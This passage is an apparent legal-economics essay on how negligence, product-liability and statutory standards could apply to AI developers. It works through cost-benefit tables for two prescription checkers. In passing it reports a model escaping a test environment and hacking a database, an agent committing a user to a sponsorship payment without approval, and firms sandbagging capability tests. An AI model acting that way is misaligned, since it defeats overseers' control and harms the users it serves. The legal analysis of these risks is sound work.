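Ramakrishnan's next example concerns a developer that wants to stop criminals from using its model for cyberattacks. The developer could train the model to refuse when it detects signs of bad intent, or it could verify users' identities and give verified users a version that helps readily, even when a request looks suspicious. Suppose 1,000 criminals a year try to get help. Trained refusals stop 600, and the other 400 get through with cover stories that would have fooled a reasonable person. Identity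 checks stop 900, and the model helps the remaining 100 despite obvious warning signs. If developers have to pay for their models' negligence, this developer would pay for 100 attacks under the identity checks and for none under the refusals. That extra liability would give it a reason to choose refusals, which let through four times as many criminals, although it might still be liable for its own negligence in making that choice.

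A defender of judging the model could reply that the court should judge the database, the identity checks and the model as one system. Ramakrishnan tests this idea with a company that runs two chatbots. A user tells one chatbot things that suggest she is suicidal, and a week later asks the other about tall buildings nearby. The second chatbot has no reason to be suspicious. Calling both chatbots a single "agent" would solve the problem, but the company could then escape by offering them on separate websites. It is simpler to ask whether the company should have watched for such warnings and acted on them.

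Judging the developer also covers accidents in which nobody has bought or used a product. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's online database. A court could examine how OpenAI had secured the test without deciding how a reasonable model would have behaved.

### When the model's behaviour is the best evidence

Claims are hard to prove under this approach. An injured user knows what the chatbot told her, but she doesn't know which tests the developer ran or which warnings it ignored. She will need experts to explain the developer's records, and Ramakrishnan points out that many of the best outside experts used to work for the leading laboratories. They may still own shares in them, and their organisations depend on the laboratories for access to models. Even a claimant who would eventually win has to pay for all this first, which lowers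 the settlement she can expect.

The developer may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI agent that schedules a hospital's operations and wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, causing the patient's death. The developer can truthfully say that it never imagined this particular mistake. Abungu replies that developers chose to build systems they can't fully interpret, often because those systems are more accurate, and should not benefit from that ignorance. Courts should therefore accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misaligned goals. But Abungu would relax the foreseeability test only when courts decide whether the developer owed a duty of care. The claimant would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

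Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine would help her do that. It builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence usually causes. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, or agrees with a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to murder him. The jury could, but would not have to, find the developer careless on that evidence alone, and the developer could respond with evidence of careful testing. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

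Even under this doctrine, a court has to judge the model to a considerable extent, because it can't recognise a malfunction without some idea of how the model should have behaved. Ramakrishnan offers several possible definitions of a malfunction. One covers behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, which is a human standard. Another covers behaviour that goes against the developer's own specific intentions for the model. This is closer to an own-capability standard, but it would expose a developer with ambitious written rules to more claims than one with hardly any. To prevent this, Ramakrishnan would also include behaviour that goes against intentions the developer was negligent not to have.

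A malfunction could also be a violation of clear safety expectations, but it is hard to say what patients clearly expect of a prescription checker. If they expect it to catch every well-known interaction, Strong and Weak both malfunctioned. If they expect it to do about as well as a pharmacist, Weak's 95 misses in 100 are malfunctions and Strong's two are not. The doctrine works well for the chatbot that encourages suicide, because the violation is clear without knowing the error rate. For ordinary errors, a court would still need one of the standards for models.

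### What one laboratory knows and what the others do

A court that judges the developer must still decide whether to set the standard by the developer's own capability or by its peers, because developers differ in knowledge and skill too. It could hold a leading laboratory to what that laboratory knows or to what laboratories usually do.

Suppose two laboratories sell prescription checkers that miss interactions when a drug appears under a foreign brand name. The tests that everyone runs don't reveal this flaw. A special test costing $200,000 would, and the flaw is cheap to fix once found. The first laboratory ran the special test, found the flaw and released its checker anyway. The second ran only the usual tests.

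If the industry's usual practice is the standard, neither laboratory is at fault. If each answers only for what it knew, the first is at fault and the second is not, which gives laboratories a reason not to run the test. Under ordinary negligence law, the first laboratory would be careless because it knew of a serious danger and could easily have removed it. To judge the second, a court would compare the test's cost with its benefit. If a new checker had a 50% chance of having such a flaw, and the flaw would injure ten people at $100,000 each, the test was worth $500,000 and the laboratory should have run it. If the chance was only 10%, the test was worth $100,000 and the second laboratory was right to skip it, though the first would still be at fault.

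The leading case on usual practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the American coast. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, so the owners could say they had followed industry custom. Learned Hand, who later wrote the formula for the cost of precautions, held them liable anyway. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision as comparing the cost of a working radio with the value of the lost cargo.

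Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the second laboratory can't defend itself simply by saying that nobody else runs the special test. The first laboratory's duty to do more than others comes instead from the superior knowledge rule. Under the two rules together, every developer must take reasonable precautions, whatever its competitors do, and a developer that knows more must act on what it knows.

Custom is still useful evidence because it shows which precautions are practical. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, trace much of its value to the experience an industry has built up over time. Hand did not trust the customs of shipowners, and a court has even less reason to trust those of AI laboratories, which have had little time to build up such experience.

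### A professional standard for AI developers?

American courts judge doctors and lawyers largely by the accepted practices of their professions, much as English courts do under *Bolam*. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) calls this the customary care standard. If courts treated AI developers as professionals, the developers' own practices would largely determine what the law requires of them.

Choi thinks courts should treat an occupation this way when it meets three conditions. The work must depend on judgment because the field is an inexact art, bad outcomes must be a serious risk even when people do the work well, and society must need the service. Choi finds that building neural networks partly meets the first condition. Developers use their discretion mainly at the start, when they choose the learning algorithm, its initial settings and some of the training data. Much of the rest is routine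 or follows established mathematics. The work meets the second condition because harm is unavoidable even when developers are competent. But in 2024 Choi did not think AI had become essential to society in the way other software had.

Choi therefore favoured strict liability for the time being. Once AI becomes an ordinary part of life, the professional standard would apply to the parts of the work on which experts can't agree, and ordinary reasonable care would apply to the rest. This is a sensible division, under which a developer could be judged as a professional when choosing training data and as an ordinary defendant when it forgets to run a standard test. The view that society does not yet need AI is less convincing now, at least for companies that now use AI to help write their software.

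Rebecca Crootof's review in Jotwell uses OpenAI to show how a developer's liability could depend on whether courts apply ordinary negligence law or a professional standard. In March 2023, OpenAI published a list of ways its model could cause harm, along with its attempts to prevent them. Under ordinary negligence law, that list is evidence that the harms were foreseeable, and a jury could decide that the attempts were inadequate. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could argue that it exceeded what custom required because it did more than most similar companies, even though it knew about the risks.

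A professional standard is riskier for AI than for medicine because only a handful of companies build the most powerful models. If there are five and one drops a test, a fifth of the industry has dropped it, whereas one hospital can't change what hundreds of thousands of doctors regard as good practice. Kierans and colleagues also complain that the companies reveal little about how they test their models and manage risks, so outsiders would struggle to find out what the custom is.

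### How courts use technical standards

AI companies increasingly cite published standards as evidence of good practice. One example is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American government's standards institute. Kierans and colleagues argue that such documents already have legal force, because American courts can use them to decide what counts as reasonable practice.

Hurwitz and Lu studied how much force technical standards have had in earlier disputes about technology. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, and selected 107 reported cases with relevant discussions of industry standards. After summarising the cases and outlining their findings, they gave the material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and drafted the main parts of the article for them to revise. They also asked it whether it had made anything up. The article is a useful survey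 of the arguments, but it doesn't measure how often each one succeeds, because the cases are not a representative sample and most disputes never produce a reported decision. The citations are also worth checking, since one footnote merges two of the cases.

The main finding is that standards are evidence and rarely decide a case. A company may be negligent even if it complied with a standard, or careful even if it did not. In a maritime case against a Michigan energy company, the court treated both the national electrical code and the company's internal rules as evidence of what due care required. The company's breach of a government permit had a much stronger effect because the permit was legally binding. The finding is probably reliable despite the limits of the sample, because it fits *The T.J. Hooper* so well. It also suggests that the claim by Kierans and colleagues is right but easy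 to overstate.

Timing will be a particular problem for AI. One court refused to accept an engineering standard published in 1975 as sufficient proof of what the industry knew in 1974. Another let an expert use a later standard for the more limited purpose of showing that a safer design had been feasible. If an AI laboratory publishes a better safety test in 2027, a claimant injured in 2026 could therefore use it to help show what was possible, but she would need other evidence that developers should have known about it.

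Hurwitz and Lu report that courts may also treat a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence when the departure increased the risk. But a safety policy does not usually create a new legal duty. A claimant who argues that it did must normally show that people relied on the policy or that it increased the danger.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some AI companies' safety rules take account of what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully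 increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates the steps Anthropic plans to take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

A respectable argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents less harm when criminals can easily use another model. Suppose two laboratories have equally capable models, and 100 people want help with a cyberattack. If both laboratories have strong safeguards, 10 of the 100 succeed. If one laboratory drops its safeguards, most of the others turn to its model and 90 succeed. If both drop them, all 100 succeed.

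Each laboratory's safeguards prevent 80 attacks if its rival is careful, but only 10 if the rival has dropped its safeguards. If an attack costs $1 million, the safeguards are worth $80 million in the first case and $10 million in the second. If they cost $20 million a year, the Hand formula requires them only while the rival is careful.

But both laboratories can make this argument. When neither has safeguards, each can truthfully say that restoring its own would prevent only 10 attacks and cost more than it saved. Together, the two sets of safeguards would prevent 90 attacks, avoiding $90 million in harm at a cost of $40 million. Each laboratory therefore has a good defense under the Hand formula, even though the industry as a whole is careless. *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't fully solve this problem, because a radio was just as useful on one tug whether or not other tugs had one, whereas a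 laboratory's safeguards become less useful when its rival has none.

OpenAI's conditions deal with part of the problem. In the example, a laboratory that followed its rival would raise the number of attacks from 90 to 100, and OpenAI would have to decide whether that increase was "meaningful". The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor should also slow a race to the bottom. But OpenAI makes these judgments itself, and a court would not have to agree with them. An injured claimant could point out that the stronger safeguards had been practical enough for OpenAI to require them. The public acknowledgement would help her case by showing that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards knowingly.

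The clauses would be more dangerous under a professional standard. If a few large laboratories lowered their safeguards because a competitor had, the weaker safeguards would become the custom and therefore the legal standard.

### Comparing products in Europe

A product liability claim might not require a court to decide how careful the developer was. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

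Under Article 7, a product is not defective solely because a better one is on the market or appears later. Weak is therefore not defective merely because Strong exists, and releasing an improved version of a model does not by itself make the old one defective. This protects cheap and older products from a standard that only the best model could meet. The rule does little to help Weak's developer in practice, because a patient can argue that anyone is entitled to expect a prescription checker to catch more than 5 in 100 dangerous interactions.

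The directive is much stricter about knowledge. A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This state-of-the-art defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the particular manufacturer knew. In the example of the two laboratories, the second could not rely on the defence merely by showing that it had never run the special test. If the test was already in the scientific literature, the defect was discoverable. The result might be different if the first laboratory had invented the test and kept it secret. If a product stays under the manufacturer's control after release, knowledge that becomes accessible during that time also counts, which matters for a model that a developer runs on its own servers and keeps updating.

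In Europe, a developer is therefore not liable merely because a competitor has a better product, but it can lose its defence if a competitor has published better knowledge. The directive also has a counterpart to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. If an obvious malfunction causes the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

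American courts disagree about whether a manufacturer's peers matter in product cases. Hurwitz and Lu report that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a manufacturer may not defend a product's design by showing that it complied with industry standards. The court reasoned that such evidence draws attention away from the product and towards the manufacturer's conduct. Ramakrishnan has almost the opposite worry, that focusing on the finished product will lead juries to neglect procedures such as monitoring users. Product law also tends to favour customers over bystanders. If a developer trains a freely downloadable model not to help create a pandemic, some biologists will find it less useful, but their expectations as customers are a poor guide to what everyone else is entitled to.

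### Duties based on computing power and revenue

Legislators can base a developer's duties on training compute or revenue, which are easier to measure than a model's ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, as Kierans and colleagues explain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and places its heaviest duties on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations therefore exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

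From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most such reports.

A threshold based on computing power resembles an own-capability standard, because computing power is a rough indicator of what a model can do, but applying it doesn't require testing the model. It will miss some capable models, because better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer calculations. A revenue threshold reflects what the developer can afford. Negligence law does not usually expect less of a poorer defendant, but publishing and maintaining a safety framework costs a small company proportionately more than a large one.

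California's legislature said in its findings for SB 53 that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the law leaves most of the details to the developers. Each large developer must publish its own framework, explain how it takes account of recognised standards and the industry's best practices, and follow that framework. The law therefore refers to a developer's peers but holds the developer mainly to what it has published. A company could comply while reserving the right to lower its safeguards when a competitor does, as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

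Neither statute gives an injured person a right to sue under it. The frameworks may still matter in negligence cases, because a claimant can compare what a developer published with what it did. The statutes also require developers to consider some behaviour that Ramakrishnan would call a malfunction. SB 53, for example, covers the risk that a model acting without meaningful human oversight causes a catastrophe through a cyberattack, or through conduct that would be murder or theft if a person did it. An ordinary mistake about a prescription falls far outside both laws.

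### The "Reasonable Agent" proposal

Another way to avoid measuring a model's ability is to require the same safety features in every system. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes this for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Its "Reasonable Agent" standard concerns what the developer built, so a court would not have to decide whether the agent's output was reasonable.

In March 2026, *The New York Times* reported one of the cases behind the proposal. A man had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would require an agent to describe any high-risk action and get the user's approval before taking it. A model skilled enough to negotiate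 a sponsorship would need this feature as much as a less capable one.

The standard has three other requirements. An agent must show how certain it is and where its information came from. It must check at suitable points that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Whoever controls the system must also keep secure records of what the agent did and what the user approved. If those records are missing, a court could draw conclusions against the company that should have kept them. This would make proof much easier, because the company could not benefit from the lack of evidence.

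Yao argues that courts can apply the standard more easily than one based on outputs, since judges and juries can see whether a feature is present without expertise in machine learning. This is convincing for the Davos agent, which either asked before committing the money or didn't. It is less convincing when the quality of a feature matters. If an agent requests approval fifty times a day, its user will learn to click "yes" without reading. Yao accepts that the checks on an agent's goals should be proportionate to the risk, and a court can't decide what is proportionate just by seeing that a check exists.

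Required features also do little about errors that the model doesn't detect. If Weak reads a dangerous prescription and doesn't detect the danger, it has no reason to ask for approval. It could display its confidence, as Yao proposes, but it might report being 99% sure that the prescription is safe. Somebody has to test how often Weak is right to find out whether that figure is reliable.

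## How each standard changes care and investment in capability

A firm that expects lawsuits will decide how much to spend on testing, extra checks and better models partly by working out what a court would require. Since the 1970s economists have modelled this decision for drivers, doctors and railways, and their work carries over fairly easily to a firm with a prescription checker. The firm must choose how carefully to use the model it has and whether to pay for a more capable one. A standard that leads it to take the right amount of care with its current model can still lead it to spend far too much or too little on capability.

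### Shavell's model of care

The usual starting point is the model that the economist Steven Shavell sets out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). An injurer spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), and an accident causes harm h. More care makes accidents rarer, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h,

and the best level of care, x*, makes this sum as small as possible. This is the Hand formula applied one step at a time, since extra care is worth taking until it costs more than the harm it prevents.

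Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both care and accidents, so the injurer's cost equals society's total cost, which is lowest at x*. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard at x*, an injurer who meets it pays x* and no damages. Spending more would bring the injurer no benefit, and spending less would add liability for accidents, raising the injurer's cost from x* to at least x* + p(x*)h. Both rules therefore produce the same care, but the remaining harm, p(x*)h, falls on the injurer under strict liability and on the victim under negligence.

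However, the best level of care depends on the injurer, so a court that wants the best care from two firms with different models may have to require different things of them. The two cases below use invented costs and do not rely on the earlier success rates for Strong and Weak. All figures are for 100 prescriptions, and the firm can run up to four extra checks on each one.

### Case A: capability makes checks cheaper

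Suppose first that a check prevents the same harm whichever model does it, but costs $4 with Weak and $1 with Strong, perhaps because a technician has to clean up Weak's output.

| Checks | Expected harm | Weak: checks + harm | Strong: checks + harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 1 | $12 | $16 | $13 |
| 2 | $7 | **$15** | $9 |
| 3 | $5 | $17 | **$8** |
| 4 | $4.50 | $20.50 | $8.50 |

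Weak should run two checks and Strong three. Replacing Weak with Strong lowers the total from $15 to $8, so society gains $7, before counting what the better model costs. The legal rule determines how much of that gain the firm receives. A common standard here requires the same number of checks from everyone.

| Rule | Firm's bill with Weak | Firm's bill with Strong | Firm's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
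| Own-capability standard | $8 | $3 | $5 |
| Common standard of 2 checks | $8 | $2 | $6 |
| Common standard of 3 checks | $12 | $3 | $9 |
| Strict liability | $15 | $8 | $7 |

Under the own-capability standard, the upgrade also raises the requirement from two checks to three. The third check reduces patients' expected harm from $7 to $5, but the firm pays for the check and gets none of the $2 benefit. Under a common standard of two checks, Strong leaves out a third check that would cost $1 and prevent $2 of harm. A common standard of three makes Weak run a check that costs $4 and prevents only $2 of harm. Weak's firm will comply, because three checks cost it $12, while two checks and full damages would cost it $15. Upgrading saves the firm $9 under this standard, partly because it ends the waste of running the third check on Weak.

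These differences can decide whether a firm invests. If the firm handles ten million prescriptions a year, each dollar in the table is worth $100,000. An upgrade costing $650,000 a year would benefit society by $700,000, but the firm would save only $500,000 under the own-capability standard and $600,000 under a common standard of two checks, so it would keep Weak. It would upgrade under strict liability. If the upgrade cost $800,000, the firm would buy it only under a common standard of three checks, and society would be better off if the firm kept Weak with two checks.

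An own-capability standard can go beyond weakening the incentive to improve and leave the injurer worse off for improving. In Ben-Shahar and Porat's example, society gains $16 when an unskilled injurer becomes skilled, but the injurer's own costs rise from $9 to $13 because the personal standard rises so much. The same can happen with the harm figures in case A. If each check costs $6, the best level is one check. If an improvement cuts that to $4, the best level is two. Society's total cost falls from $18 to $15, but the firm's cost rises from $6 to $8, so the firm would turn down even a free improvement.

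Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest that courts could solve this by judging injurers by the skill they should have acquired, not the skill they have. Weak's firm could not then defend itself by saying that its checks were expensive if a sensible firm would have bought Strong. They accept that this requires a lot of information. The court would need to know what the better model would have cost this firm, as well as what a check costs.

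### Case B: capability makes mistakes rarer

Now suppose that a check costs $3 with either model, but Strong causes half as much harm as Weak at every level of checking.

| Checks | Cost of checks | Weak: harm | Weak: total | Strong: harm | Strong: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20 | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 | $3 | $12 | $15 | $6 | **$9** |
| 2 | $6 | $7 | **$13** | $3.50 | $9.50 |
| 3 | $9 | $5 | $14 | $2.50 | $11.50 |
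| 4 | $12 | $4.50 | $16.50 | $2.25 | $14.25 |

Weak should still run two checks, but Strong should run only one, because its second check would cost $3 but prevent only $2.50 of harm. Society gains $4 from the upgrade.

| Rule | Firm's bill with Weak | Firm's bill with Strong | Firm's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-capability standard | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| Common standard of 2 checks | $6 | $6 | $0 |
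| Strict liability | $13 | $9 | $4 |

Under the common standard, the firm got most of the gain in case A but gets none here. It has halved the harm its model does, but the court judges care by the number of checks, which hasn't changed.

Ben-Shahar and Porat find the same reversal when injurers differ in how dangerous they are. In their example, turning a risky injurer into a safe one benefits society by $12 under personal standards, because the total cost falls from $29 to $17. The injurer would have no reason to make the change under a uniform standard and too much reason under a personal one, which would cut the injurer's spending on care by $20, from $26 to $6. With less care taken, expected harm would rise from $3 to $11, and victims would bear that increase.

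One equation covers all of these results, as long as the firm meets the standard:

society's gain = firm's saving on care + fall in the harm left with victims.

Under an own-capability standard, this is 7 = 5 + 2 in case A, 4 = 3 + 1 in case B, and 12 = 20 − 8 in Ben-Shahar and Porat's example of the risky injurer. The firm's incentive to invest in capability is right only if the harm left with victims stays the same or the firm has to pay for that harm.

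The zero in case B also depends on what the court measures. Suppose the common standard limited expected harm to $7 instead of requiring two checks. Weak would still need two checks, but Strong would need only one, so the firm would save $3 by upgrading. This is a reason to prefer benchmarks based on failure rates, such as the one Diamantis proposes, to lists of required precautions. The level of the limit still matters. If it were $6, Weak would need three checks and Strong one, and the firm would save $6 from an upgrade worth $4.

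A court could encourage investment by requiring less than the best level of care from Strong. Suppose the better model costs an extra $3.25 per 100 prescriptions. Under the own-capability standard, the firm stays with Weak because switching would save it only $3, even though society would gain $4. If the court required Strong to check only half of its prescriptions, the checks would cost $1.50 and expected harm would be $8. The firm would save $4.50 and buy the better model. The total, including the model, would be $12.75, compared with $13 for Weak. But patients' expected harm would rise from $7 with Weak to $8, and it would be hard to explain to an injured patient that the court had excused the missing check to encourage progress.

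### Should a more capable model take more care?

In case A the better model should run more checks than Weak, and in case B it should run fewer. *Lost in Translation* (Korsmo, 2013) makes this distinction between people who can take precautions more easily and people who cause less harm with the same precautions. Korsmo complains that economists had focused almost entirely on the first kind of difference, though the two lead to "sharply different prescriptions".

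The reason is easy to see if c is the cost of a check, D is the harm that the next check would prevent with Weak, and s is the model's harm as a share of Weak's. Another check is worthwhile when

c < s × D.

With Weak, the four checks prevent $8, $5, $2 and $0.50 of harm, respectively. Case A lowers c from $4 to $1, so the third check becomes worthwhile. Case B leaves c at $3 but halves s, so the second check is no longer worthwhile. If Strong had both advantages over the Weak of case A, the total would be $5.50 with either two or three checks, so a far better model might need about as many checks as a poor one.

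Economists who considered only the burden of precautions reached some odd conclusions. Ben-Shahar and Porat quote Korsmo's remark that the usual assumptions imply "unskilled drivers should be allowed to drive faster than skilled drivers". They answer, as they do for the driver who is hopeless with gadgets, that someone who is bad at one precaution may need to take more of another.

The superior knowledge rule can handle both cases if courts remember that it requires only reasonable use of ability. In case A, that means running the cheap third check. In case B, Strong already uses its ability every time it reads a prescription correctly, and requiring extra checks just because the model is good would waste money.

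Under an own-capability standard, firms have reason to mislead the court in opposite directions in the two cases. In case A, Strong's firm gains by passing its model off as Weak, which gives it a reason to sandbag a capability test. It then runs two checks instead of three and saves $1, while patients' expected harm rises by $2. In case B, Weak's firm gains by passing its model off as Strong. It then runs one check instead of two and saves $3, while patients' expected harm rises by $5. Neither deception would help under strict liability or a rule requiring the same number of checks for both models, because what the firm pays would not depend on what the court believed about its model.

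Ben-Shahar and Porat also consider a hybrid, asymmetric standard, under which each injurer must meet the higher of the personal standard and the common one. They show that it improves care without letting less able injurers do less, but it doesn't solve the investment problem. With a minimum of two checks, the firm saves $5 in case A, the same as under the own-capability standard, and nothing in case B, the same as under the common standard. In each case, the hybrid gives the firm the weaker of those two standards' incentives to invest. A minimum of one check would restore the $3 saving in case B, so a court that adopts an asymmetric standard has a reason not to set the minimum too high.

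### Liability that rises gradually

The calculations so far assume that a firm that misses the standard pays for all the harm its model does. Causation rules often limit what it pays. Miceli (2006), in *On Negligence Rules and Self-Selection*, gives the example of a speeding train that hits a car stalled on a crossing. The railway is not liable for damage that the train would have done even at the speed limit. Similarly, a firm that runs two checks when the law requires three should pay only for the harm that the third would have prevented.

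This limit changes how firms respond to a standard that doesn't suit them. In Ben-Shahar and Porat's example, an unskilled injurer would have to spend $24 to meet the common standard. Low care costs $9 and creates $12 of extra expected harm, so the injurer prefers to break the standard and pay the $12, for a total of $21. Low care is also the best level for that person. Ben-Shahar and Porat call this self-personalisation. It works only when the standard is too strict, because an injurer whose standard is too lenient has no reason to exceed it.

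Miceli's solution sets the standard at the best level of care for the injurer whose care is cheapest, and increases liability gradually as others fall further below it. In case A the standard would be three checks. Meeting it costs $3 with Strong and $12 with Weak. But Weak's firm can spend only $10 by running two checks for $8 and paying for $2 of extra harm. Each model therefore runs its best number of checks, and the firm saves $7 by upgrading, which equals the gain to society. The court doesn't need to know what a check costs Weak's firm.

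Both firms would take the right amount of care even if the damages were somewhat wrong. Any expected liability between $1 and $4 for stopping at two checks would do. Below $1, Strong's firm would drop its third check, and above $4, Weak's firm would add one. Investment is more sensitive to errors in damages, because the firm's saving from the upgrade is $5 plus whatever Weak's firm pays in damages, and that saving is right only if the payment is $2.

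Case B is less encouraging. Weak now has the highest best level of care, so the standard would be two checks, which a firm using Weak meets for $6. A firm using Strong runs one check for $3, is found negligent, and pays $2.50 for the extra harm, a total of $5.50. Both models again get the right number of checks, but the firm saves only 50 cents from an upgrade worth $4. It gets no credit for having the safer model because the causation rule compares Strong after one check with Strong after two, not with Weak.

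Proving causation is another difficulty. After two checks in case A, $7 of expected harm remains, and a third check would prevent $2 of it. An injured patient who can offer only these averages has a 29% chance that the missing check would have saved her. Courts normally require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not, so she and every other patient with the same evidence would lose. Both firms could then skip the third check without paying damages. Causation is easier to prove for AI than for the train if the missing check is a piece of software, because an expert can run it on the actual prescription and see whether it catches the mistake. Miceli's scheme would therefore suit automated checks better than most human precautions, although Miceli says that designing the full version could cost as much as setting an individual standard for everyone. Courts would also have to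 raise the ordinary standard, because it reflects the average person's costs rather than the lowest.

### The case for never asking more of the ablest

Baker and Parameswaran (2023), in *Reasonableness*, use a more recent model to reach a very different conclusion. They recommend a common standard for most people and a lower one for the least able, but never a higher one for the most able. Their reason is that the people involved don't know how burdensome care is for each other. The court in their model knows this exactly, so their argument doesn't rely on ability being hard to measure.

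Their main example is a motorist and a pedestrian who are strangers. In the simplest version, the risk depends only on whichever of them takes less care. If the motorist takes three units of care and the pedestrian takes one, two of the motorist's units are wasted. A motorist who finds care easy would waste a lot of effort if the court demanded as much care as she could easily take, because the next pedestrian probably won't match it. A common standard coordinates how much care the two take. The court does best to require the amount that would suit two average people, even though it could set a separate standard for each.

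The same reasoning explains why courts excuse the least able. Suppose a unit of care costs the average person $10. If nobody's cost is above $20, everyone faces the same standard. If a few people's costs are higher, the court excuses those with the highest costs and sets a personal standard for each of them. It can then raise the standard for everyone else, because that standard no longer has to suit the people it excused. Baker and Parameswaran present this as a reply to Ben-Shahar and Porat, arguing that even if big data showed a court everyone's abilities, strangers who meet for a few seconds on a road still wouldn't know each other's.

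The model only partly describes the law. Baker and Parameswaran cite a case in which a court refused to hold professional truck drivers to a higher standard, but in *Dakter* the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's instruction to consider the skill of a reasonable truck driver. Baker and Parameswaran also give the example of a 16-year-old who was excused after jumping from a stopped ski lift at night. She was the injured plaintiff, so the case fits Dorfman's observation that courts make allowances mainly for people who are protecting themselves.

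The argument applies more strongly to AI when someone else has to match the model's care. A patient who takes the tablets she is given usually can't do anything about a missed interaction. There, Baker and Parameswaran's single-actor version supports more care from anyone who can provide it more easily, which means three checks from Strong in case A. The argument is stronger when the model only warns a pharmacist. If she reads no more than two warnings per prescription, a third is wasted, however easily Strong can produce it. Even then, the developer and the pharmacy have a contract and can find out what each other will do, and Baker and Parameswaran accept that tailored duties work better with this information. The group under the common standard also shrinks, and eventually disappears, as one party's care becomes a better substitute for the other's.

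Their excuse for the least able would not help Weak's firm much either. People in the model cannot change their cost of care, so excusing them does not discourage improvement. A firm can replace its model, so excusing it could. The discussion of licensing is more relevant. When a licence keeps the least able people out of an activity, the common standard for everybody else can be higher. A regulator could allow a higher standard in the same way by keeping very poor prescription checkers off the market.

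### Strict liability as a comparison

Strict liability gives the firm the right incentive in both cases because the firm pays for everything that changes. It also affects choices that a negligence standard leaves out. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. A court can rarely find this out, so it can't include it in the standard. A driver who only wants to avoid a finding of negligence therefore has no reason to look more often, but a strictly liable driver does, because looking prevents accidents the driver would have to pay for. Much of what makes a model good is also hard for a court to assess. A court can count the checks a pharmacy ran, but it would struggle to judge thousands of small decisions about training data. In case B, the model's capability is the part of care that the common standard leaves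 out.

Negligence also encourages too much of a risky activity. Shavell gives the example of walking a dog that might bite a stranger. In one table, each walk costs the owner $3 in care and causes $10 of expected harm even with proper care. The first three walks are worth $40, $20 and $9 to the owner. The third is worth less than its full cost of $13, but a careful owner pays only $3 and takes it anyway. Similarly, a firm that uses Weak in case A and meets its standard pays $8 per 100 prescriptions, while the full cost is $15. If automation is worth $10 to the firm, it will automate, and patients will bear the remaining harm. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* makes such harm central to its critique of the Hand formula.

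One good reason most accident law still uses negligence is that full compensation under strict liability may leave victims with less reason to prevent accidents themselves. Shavell shows that a defence of contributory negligence, which denies damages to careless victims, can restore their incentive to take care. But courts then have to decide what careful victims do, which removes some of the simplicity that made strict liability attractive. The weaker incentive matters less when the injury is serious, since few patients would hide a prescription from their pharmacist because they expected damages.

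Strict liability also works badly when the firm can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the firm in case A has Weak and can pay only 60 cents of each dollar of harm. Two checks would cost it $8 plus $4.20 in damages, or $12.20. One check would cost $4 plus $7.20, or $11.20, so it would run only one. Under a negligence standard that requires two checks, it would run both, because $8 with no liability is less than $11.20. So the advantage of strict liability depends on firms having enough money or insurance to cover the harm they might cause.

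Shavell's basic model also assumes that people care only about average losses. *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* (Franzoni, 2025) drops this assumption because insurance often carries a loading of 30% to 40% and people strongly dislike uncertain losses. Franzoni concludes that courts should require more care under negligence, which leaves victims to insure themselves against the remaining accidents. In case B, if patients paid 35% more than their expected harm for full insurance, Strong's total would be $11.10 with one check and about $10.73 with two, so Strong's best level would rise to two checks, the same as Weak's.

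### Which assumptions fit AI firms

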